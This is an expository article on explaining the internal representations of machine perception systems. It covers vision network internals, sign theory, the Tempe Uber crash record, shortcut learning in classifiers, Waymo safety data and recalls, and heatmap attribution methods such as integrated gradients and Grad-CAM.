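# Explainability of machine perception: making inner representations intelligible to people

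## What is there inside a perceptual system to convey?

Explainability of machine perception is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to make the inner workings of perceptual systems intelligible to people. A perceptual system is a machine that turns sensor data, such as images, sound or the laser range measurements of lidar, into estimates of what is in the world. Examples include the vision network of a self-driving car and a program that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and suspect. Nearly all such systems now use neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on examples.

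Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) begin *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on network internals, by pointing out that engineers write a network's training procedure but not what the network learns. Someone who wants to know why a car braked at an empty crossing will find no line about crossings in its software, only numbers, well over a million of them for a single picture. Drivers, clinicians and accident investigators may need to make sense of these numbers, as well as engineers. To help them, researchers have developed heatmaps laid over the image, example pictures, named concepts, sentences and dashboard displays. Each represents some of the numbers, and how well it does so depends on what the numbers encode.

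### One street image, from pixels to output

Image networks often work on small pictures. A photograph of a street at 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, consists of 150,528 numbers, which any screen can display as a picture. There is no similarly natural way to display the numbers that the network computes from them.

A convolutional neural network (CNN), the older of the two main designs, processes the picture with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 5 by 5. The computer lays the grid over one corner of the picture, multiplies each value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, replaces a negative total with zero and stores the result. Then it shifts the grid along and repeats this. Each place in the network that produces such a number is a unit, and the number is its activation for that input. Together, the activations of one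 filter make a map of where its pattern occurs. For example, if the weights are positive on one half of the grid and negative on the other, the map has high values along parts of the van's outline. Each later layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's maps and draws on a wider area of the picture. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of a CNN and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. Barez and colleagues count this work among the first modern studies of network internals.

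*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main alternative, the vision transformer, which changes the design behind language models as little as possible. A language model works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and relates every token to every other. Treating each pixel as a token would be impractical, because an image of this size has 50,176 pixels (*Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, 2023), which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. The vision transformer therefore cuts the image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each as a token, which reduces the number of pairs to about 38,000.

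Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 × 3). A trained matrix converts them into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, which in the smallest model of the paper happens to have 768 entries as well. The network adds a further vector to mark the patch's position. At the head of the sequence it puts one extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and serves to collect information about the whole. Twelve layers follow. Apart from a normalisation step, each performs two operations on the set of vectors *z*:

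*z′* = *z* + attention(*z*)

*z″* = *z′* + MLP(*z′*)

Attention computes, for each vector, how much weight to give to every vector in the sequence, then adds in a mixture of them in those proportions. The vector for a patch of bicycle wheel can thus pick up information from the patch with the rider's helmet. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the class token's vector is the network's summary of the image, called its embedding. A final stage turns the embedding into one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score, perhaps "bicycle". The layers' outputs alone contain about 1.8 million activations (197 vectors × 768 entries × 12 layers).

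A label is the simplest kind of output. A detector draws boxes around objects such as vans and cyclists, and a driving system outputs a trajectory, the path the car is to follow. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of its own software, describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time. The encoder produces embeddings and a structured list of the objects in the scene. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the list contains dozens of items, including other vehicles, pedestrians, fire hydrants and traffic cones. A decoder takes the embeddings, the list and the output of a vision-language model that handles rare and complicated scenes. It then predicts what other road users will do and generates the trajectory.

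Only part of what a modern car's perceptual system represents is in a form that people can read. Waymo passes embeddings between the components because they are more expressive than the list, so a screen that shows only the list leaves out anything else in the embeddings that may have affected the steering.

### What the numbers depend on

The two designs differ in where information sits, which matters in practice to anyone trying to display the inside of a network. In a CNN, an early activation can depend only on the few pixels under the filter, and the filter responds to a wheel the same way wherever it appears in the picture. A vision transformer starts with almost no such structure and has to learn spatial relations from data. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured the distance between the image patches that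 attention combined, averaging over 5,000 examples. Even in the lowest layers, some attention mechanisms mixed neighbouring patches while others mixed patches from all over the picture. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of 1.3 million labelled photographs, did not learn to mix neighbouring patches in their early layers, and they also performed much worse.

A mark on the cyclist's patch may therefore partly reflect something at the other end of the street. But Raghu and colleagues also found that in a transformer's final layer, the vector for a patch still resembled its own part of the image most strongly. The match was much looser in the CNN they used for comparison. So it is reasonable, though not entirely safe, to treat a transformer's patch vectors as representing particular places in the image.

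Training matters as much as design. A supervised classifier learns from images that people have sorted into fixed categories, such as ImageNet's 1,000. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs to give each image an embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The DINO family learns from images alone. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) built that model's main training set by selecting 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion on Instagram.

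With CLIP, one can measure how well the street photograph matches the phrase "a cyclist passing a van" by comparing their embeddings. A network trained only on images, such as DINOv3, has no text embeddings to compare unless engineers add them afterwards, though its vectors may still separate the cyclist from the van well. Both are vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* that the complexity of these models makes them particularly hard to explain, yet researchers increasingly use them to build self-explaining models.

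### Why nobody can read the vector

The embedding of the street photograph is a list of 768 unlabeled numbers, beginning 0.31, −1.20, 0.07. The meaning of the first entry depends on which images raise or lower it and on how later weights use it, and neither appears in the list. Looking up the entries one at a time would not help much either, since, as Raghu and colleagues point out, networks distribute what they encode across many units. One could even rotate the whole embedding, replacing every entry with a mixture of all the entries, and adjust the final matrix to undo the rotation, which would change all 768 numbers without changing any output.

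The geometry stays the same under this kind of reshuffling, so many researchers look for meaning in directions. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which amounts to a fixed weighting of the layer's units. For example, a feature in a two-unit layer might weight one unit by 0.6 and the other by 0.8. If the activations are 3 and 4, the feature has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If they are 4 and −3, its strength is zero, although both units are active. In the simplest case, the feature involves only one unit, and the two coincide.

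In InceptionV1, a CNN for classifying photographs, Olah and colleagues studied a family of units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. When they rotated a picture, one unit's activation faded as the next one's rose. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how the original worked, and the copy behaved much like the original. In later layers of the same network, units for wheels and windows feed into a unit for cars. After thousands of hours of inspecting units, they concluded that most units, or at least most directions in activation space, can be understood. They call this claim speculative and note that other researchers doubt it. Some of these researchers think vision networks rely mainly on texture and on patterns no person would notice.

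Unit 55 in layer 4e of the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle property that these share and found none; images synthesised to drive the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated properties, are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that a network has more features to store than it has units, so features are spread across units and overlap. Polysemantic units make a computation much harder to trace, because if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

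How many units count as polysemantic depends partly on how broadly one defines a concept. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. No similarly natural category covers the unit that responds to cats and cars. Researchers now train auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures.

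### Signs and their readers

Siméoni and colleagues make DINOv3's patch vectors visible as colours. Each vector in the largest model has 4,096 entries. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical procedure, finds the three directions along which the vectors differ most, and each patch's values along those directions set its amounts of red, green and blue. In an aerial photograph, roads, houses and greenery come out in different colours. The colour picture is a sign, meaning anything people see or hear that stands for an internal state of the machine.

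The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce developed a theory of signs between the 1860s and 1910 whose basic structure fits this situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, signifying always involves a sign, the object it stands for, and an interpretant, which is roughly the understanding that the sign produces in its interpreter. A molehill on a lawn is a sign, the mole is its object, and the gardener's realisation that a mole is around is the interpretant. The object constrains the sign. A heap of earth can signify a mole because moles make such heaps, but the heap's colour hardly matters because it varies with the soil. The sign shapes the interpretant by directing attention to the sign's connection with the object.

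For machine perception, the object is the internal state, the sign is the colour picture, heatmap or label, and the interpretant is what the recipient, the person for whom the sign is meant, concludes about the machine. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024) instead treats the system's output as the sign and the thing in the world as the object. This suits a person who wants to know whether an answer is right, but it suits the study of errors less well. When a network mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, an investigator needs to find out about the internal state that made the car brake, since there is no pedestrian to serve as the object.

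Peirce's two relations give two tests for a sign. A sign is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computed or what drove its output, and intelligible if its recipient draws the right conclusion about the model from it. A sign can be clear but unfaithful. Suppose an engineer labels unit 55 "cat", and the unit then responds to the front of the van in the street photograph. A colleague who reads the label understands it but wrongly concludes that the network has detected a cat.

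Misreading is a separate failure. In the colour picture from DINOv3, similar colours mean only that the patch vectors are similar along three directions, and the choice of colour for each direction is arbitrary. A viewer who takes a green area for vegetation because it is green has drawn a false conclusion from a correct picture. Lindley, Coulton and colleagues (2020) describe a cruder case in *Signs of the Time*, which also starts from Peirce. They searched image libraries for icons that represent artificial intelligence, found mostly brains and robots, and judged that these suggest a thinking machine where there is only software for recognising patterns. This was the judgement of designers looking at icons, and tests with human subjects are needed to find out how recipients interpret a sign.

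A sign can be faithful but unintelligible, or the reverse. The printout of 768 numbers is as faithful as a sign can be, but it is useless because people cannot interpret it. Intelligibility also depends on the recipient, and Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that an explanation that satisfies one user may not satisfy another. For example, the engineer who built the colour picture knows that green does not mean grass, but other viewers may not.

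Whether a sign is faithful also depends on what it is meant to report. Suppose the car slows down behind the van. The boxes around the van and the cyclist on the dashboard screen show what the model detected, but not which of the two, if either, made the car slow down. A sign of what drove the decision has to come from the part of the computation that led to the braking, as do captions like "approaching stopped vehicle", which *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes. A sign can also report how sure the model is. Classifiers usually convert their scores into fractions that add up to one, so the screen might show "cyclist, 0.9". A passenger will take this to mean that the network is right nine times out of ten when it gives such a figure. The network may well be right less often, because training it to pick the correct label does not by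 itself make the fractions match how often it is right.

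## Why does an autonomous perceiver need to show its internal states?

People need boxes or captions on a dashboard because a car's driving often does not reveal what its perceptual system has registered. Suppose the car in the street photograph stops. The network may have detected the cyclist. It may have registered an obstacle that does not exist, for example by classifying a shadow as a pedestrian. Or it may have missed the cyclist, and a separate emergency brake with its own radar stopped the car. These stops look alike from the pavement, but a safety operator should respond to them differently. If the car stopped for the cyclist, she only has to wait. If it stopped for a shadow, she should drive on and report the error. If only the backup worked, she should take the car out of service, because its main system cannot be relied on to detect the next cyclist.

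Philosophers of science say that evidence underdetermines a hypothesis when it fits rival hypotheses equally well. A machine's behaviour underdetermines its perception in this sense. If *s* is the machine's internal state and *a* = *g*(*s*) is the action that follows, *g* maps a vast number of states onto a handful of actions, so nobody can work back from *a* to *s*. More observations narrow down the possible states. If a car stops near a cyclist, an engineer can replay the scene in simulation without the cyclist. If the car still stops, the cyclist was not the reason. With enough such tests, behaviour alone would settle most practical questions. But an operator or an accident investigator usually has only one event to go on, and the engineer has to think of the right variation to test, which is hard when nobody suspected the cause.

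Waymo's recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describe cars that could detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) concerns cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. A bystander who saw a robotaxi drive into deep water or past a school bus might well assume that it had not detected the hazard. Training the network on more pictures of floods and buses would not have fixed these faults, because the cars had already detected the hazards.

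### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's automated driving software in a test struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

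Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class, such as following the lane, and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already located it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history. It gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it could predict that they would cross if it kept classifying them as pedestrians long enough to measure their movement.

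| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
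| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. To detect this, the software had to compare her successive positions, but it discarded the earlier ones each time it reclassified her. Several times it kept the same classification long enough to accumulate a few positions, but each time it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to Uber's design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

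At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. Uber had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

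The operator had a tablet that displayed the route and the car's movement. Nothing in the NTSB's description suggests that the tablet also showed detected objects or their classifications, and she received no alert when action suppression began. She was also looking down towards where she had put her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

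A better visual display probably would not have saved Herzberg, since the operator was not looking at the tablet either. A sound might have helped, but the software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then, the main sign of trouble was the unstable classification. An alert could have reported this more than three seconds before impact, when the car was still over 60 metres away. Whether that would have been useful depends on how often the software's classifications of harmless objects changed in the same way. If this happened at every other junction, operators would have learned to ignore the sound.

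The record was much more useful to the investigators. It showed that the radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and that the software had reported no sensor failure. Someone who saw only a video of the car hitting her without braking would naturally conclude that the sensors had missed her. The fault lay in how the software handled the detections afterwards, and Uber changed it to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's own estimate, given to the NTSB, that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

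The Volvo SUV also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available alongside its own. That was sensible, but it meant an onlooker could no longer tell which system had stopped the car.

The investigators could read the record because Uber's engineers had designed the software to pass named classes from one stage to the next. The record did not show why the lidar data produced "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. In a car whose components exchange embeddings, as some of Waymo's do, much more of the record would be numbers that somebody has to translate before investigators can read them.

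### Right for the wrong reason

In Tempe the outputs were wrong, but a network can also produce correct outputs for a long time while relying on something irrelevant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Training favours any pattern that predicts the labels, even if it has nothing to do with the object. The test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so the pattern predicts their labels too and the network scores well.

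The best-known example is a horse classifier described in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The classifier, of an older type than today's neural networks, had learned to recognise horses well from a standard set of photographs. But when the researchers made heatmaps of which regions had counted towards the answer "horse", the highest scores often fell on a line of small print in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried this tag, which named their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, it answered "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed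 that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary movements of the people who asked the questions.

In medicine the consequences are more serious. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The probability that it scored a randomly chosen pneumonia case higher than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia was 0.93 on new X-rays from these two institutions, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of those from NIH, so recognising the hospital was a good way to guess the diagnosis. A network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal letters that technicians place at the edge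 of the image to mark left and right.

The drop in Indiana does not by itself prove that the network relied on which hospital an X-ray came from, since the patients and equipment also differed. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each of the two institutions. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one as at the other, the network did better on X-rays from those two institutions than when it was equally common at both, but it did not improve on X-rays from Indiana.

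Later studies found the same problem in other systems. *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost without error. The networks did much worse on images from other hospitals, and they relied partly on text markers and the patient's position. Training without labels does not remove the problem. *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) found that a medical version of CLIP also relied partly on written annotations when used to classify COVID-19 X-rays. A flaw in a foundation model like this can carry over to every application built on it.

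Outside tests can reveal some shortcuts. In the X-ray studies, the first sign of trouble was a lower score at another hospital. But the lower score did not reveal the role of the metal letters, and a hospital that buys such a system may have no images from a second hospital to test it on. In the horse example, the researchers found the tag by using a heatmap, then confirmed its role by editing pictures and observing how the output changed.

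### The case for judging by results

None of this proves that people need signs of a car's internal states before they can trust it. They mostly want a car that does not hurt anyone, and injuries can be counted. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes with injuries over the full distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

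Waymo has an interest in these figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is consistent with them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and they counted only 64 in driverless operation. They also relied on mileage figures that Waymo publishes voluntarily and its competitors do not. Still, it is hard to explain such a large difference by how the crashes were counted.

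Crash rates reflect every kind of fault that leads to a crash, including faults nobody has thought of, and measuring them requires no theory of how the network works. An explanation covers only what its designers thought to report, and even that may be wrong. If a car that nobody can interpret is in fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers, keeping it off the road until somebody can interpret it will cause avoidable injuries. I would not want to defend a legibility requirement that overrides such evidence.

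The figures were of little use, however, when Waymo's cars started driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, where they drove between the cones. Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" near the merge, guessing at its internal state from its behaviour. Waymo's engineers have the logs and may know more than is in the filing.

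Waymo updated the software to improve recognition and priorities, and its cars returned to the freeways on 25 June. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). When it announced the recall, it was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

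Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Even a freeway comparison would have given no warning that cars were driving in closed lanes, because Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries there. A car that drives through a work zone without crashing adds to the miles driven, so it slightly lowers the crash rate.

Counting entries into construction zones, instead of crashes, was enough to show that the June update had not solved the problem. But this count also measures only behaviour, so it could not show whether the cars still failed to recognise some zones or now recognised them but gave them too little weight. The regulator wants proof that the cars reliably detect construction zones and respond to them. Waymo could try to provide it from trips alone, but this is slow. If a car passes *n* closures without entering any, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate of entry is below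 about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 closures without an entry, and the count arguably has to restart after a major software update. Evidence about why the cars entered would help engineers choose which closures to test.

Waymo does not rely on crash statistics alone either. It describes them as a retrospective check, not meant to establish what is "safe enough". Before releasing new software, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It needs some such argument because a new version has no crash record yet.

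### Can an explanation do without the inside?

Others accept that people need explanations but deny that these have to reveal anything about the machine's workings. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2023) starts from how people explain themselves to each other. When a colleague asks why you left early, you give a reason that fits the question without describing what happened in your brain, and the colleague can accept it, dispute it or ask for more. Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Esposito holds that communication never gives anyone access to another person's thoughts and works well without it. On this view, an explanation is a reformulation, and it succeeds if the other party understands enough to respond.

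She applies this to machines. A separate process can produce the explanation afterwards and suit it to whoever is asking. The information in it may differ from what the machine used, and she expects it usually will. This would remove the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability, since nobody would have to simplify the network to make it explainable. It would also end what she considers a double standard, in which people demand the real causes from algorithms but accept rationalisations from one another.

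Esposito is right that a full view of the internal state is neither necessary nor helpful, since a clinician gains nothing from seeing 768 numbers. The problem is explanations that don't depend on the internal state. For example, an X-ray network that relies on the metal letters could be paired with a second program that writes reasons for its diagnoses in good medical language. If the program reports shadowing in the lower left lung, the doctor understands this and can object that the shadow is an old scar, so by Esposito's standard the explanation has succeeded. But the doctor has learned nothing about the letters and has no reason to be more careful when the hospital changes its equipment. Esposito accepts part of this. She writes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that people will use the results well, and that ignoring how a machine works may mean giving up control if the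 machine is opaque to everyone.

The double standard is also less clear than it seems. People accept each other's reasons when little is at stake, but look for other evidence when more is. After the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators used video from the camera facing the operator to time her glances, and found that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

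The software's record from the same drive was also a reformulation, with a few words replacing a mass of sensor readings. It was useful because each word was a value the software had used to predict Herzberg's path. If a second program had written a plausible account from the video afterwards, it would probably have described her as a pedestrian, and the investigators might have looked for the fault in the brakes.

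## Which parts of the scene counted towards the decision?

Engineers would usually start with a heatmap to find out whether the car in the street photograph slowed down for the van or for the cyclist. A heatmap is an image overlay that gives each region a score, also called an attribution, for how much it contributed to an output.

A heatmap explains a single number. For a classifier, this is normally the score of one label, such as "cyclist". For a detector or a driving system, the engineer first has to choose the number, perhaps the score of one box or the planned speed a second from now. The choice matters because the pixels that raised the "cyclist" score may not have affected the braking.

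### Gradients and baselines

The simplest heatmaps show the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for all 150,528 numbers of the photograph in one backward pass. The computer colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. These heatmaps tend to look speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

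The gradient can be zero for an input that mattered to the decision. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Similarly, when a network's score for "cyclist" is already near its maximum, small changes to the wheel may hardly affect the score, even though erasing the wheel would lower it.

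Another simple method multiplies the gradient for each input by that input's value. In a linear model, this gives exactly what each input adds to the output. In other models, the attributions may not add up to the output. For example, *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂ has an output of 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient is 3 for *x*₁ and 2 for *x*₂, so the attributions are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. They add up to 12, twice the output, because the method credits each input with the whole product.

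Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to avoid both problems. The method needs a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of a signal, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies the average by how far each input number has moved:

IG*ᵢ*(*x*) = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

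In the example with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are (2α, 3α). The gradient for *x*₁ is 3α, which averages 1.5, so its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient for *x*₂ is 2α, which averages 1, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3. Together they make 6, which equals *f*(2, 3) − *f*(0, 0). The attributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. For a real network, the computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

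Completeness fixes the total but not how the method divides it. Other baselines give different answers for the same function at the same point:

| Baseline | Attribution of *x*₁ | Attribution of *x*₂ | Sum | Output minus baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 − 1 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is near zero, but (0, 0) and (0, 3) both meet this condition. With (0, 3), *x*₂ gets zero attribution because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. Similarly, with a black baseline, a black pixel in an image always gets zero attribution, even if the network relies heavily on a bicycle's dark tyres.

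Integrated gradients has been proved to be the only method of its kind that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. The qualification "of its kind" matters because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, are calculated by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging each input's effect over every possible order. SHAP, a popular family of methods, approximates them. For a function that returns the smaller of *x*₁ and *x*₂, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

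### Regions instead of pixels

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, produces smoother heatmaps by working on the maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer. For each filter *k*, it averages the gradient of the score over all positions in the filter's map *Aᵏ*. This average is the filter's weight *αₖ*. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

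heatmap = max(0, Σ*ₖ* *αₖAᵏ*)

Suppose a filter for wheels has weight 0.5 for "cyclist" and a filter for tarmac has weight −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the heatmap's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where they are 0 and 5, the total is −1 and the heatmap is blank there. The last layer often has only 7 by 7 positions, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph, so a distant pedestrian may fit inside one position. Enlarging this small grid produces the soft blobs in a typical Grad-CAM picture.

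Masking methods need no access to the network's internals. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and records the score each time. A pixel's attribution is the average score over the masked pictures in which that pixel stayed visible. If the cyclist score averages 0.8 when the wheel is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, the wheel's pixels get a high attribution. But masked pictures look unlike anything in the training data, so if the score falls when a grey patch covers the wheel, the cause may be the missing wheel or the patch itself.

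Masking is also slow. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) timed 13 methods and found that Grad-CAM took about 27 milliseconds per image, integrated gradients 480 and RISE 670. Sliding a blank square across the picture took 11 seconds, which is acceptable for investigating an accident but too slow for use in a moving car.

### Why attention is not attribution

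Gradient and masking methods work on a vision transformer without changes. Grad-CAM needs some adaptation. The patch vectors, arranged in their 14 by 14 grid, replace the filter maps. In the original design, the model computes its output from the class token's final vector alone, so the gradient at the final patch vectors is zero. Engineers therefore take the gradient just before the last attention operation.

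A transformer also contains numbers that look like a ready-made heatmap, namely the weights with which the class token's attention mixes in the patches. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers:

*Rₗ* = ½(*Aₗ* + *I*)*Rₗ*₋₁

Here *Aₗ* is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, and the identity matrix *I* accounts for the vector each layer carries forward alongside the mixture. The class token's row in the final table becomes the heatmap.

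An attention weight only gives the share of a patch's vector in the mixture. The effect on the score also depends on what the vector contains and what later layers do with it. Suppose a patch of sky has a weight of 0.9 and content worth 0 to the cyclist score, while a patch of wheel has a weight of 0.1 and content worth 5. The sky contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the wheel 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, yet the attention map highlights the sky. The weights also have no sign and aren't tied to a particular label, so attention rollout gives the same map for "cyclist" as for "van". *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) left attention-based methods out of its comparison of heatmaps on CLIP because earlier research had found only a weak correlation between attention weights and relevance to the decision.

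AttnLRP does better by starting from the score and dividing it up backwards through every operation, including attention, so the content of the vectors counts too. In tests by Nishankar and colleagues on the plain vision transformer, AttnLRP's highest-scoring pixel was inside a box around the object in 83% of images. The figure for attention rollout was 64%, barely above the 61% for a pixel picked at random.

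### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap that traces the outline of the cyclist may not show how the model reached its output, even though it looks right. Bent, Houliston and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* about maps that look biologically meaningful to an expert. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known demonstration of the problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmaps. Because this wipes out everything the network has learned, a faithful heatmap should change a great deal.

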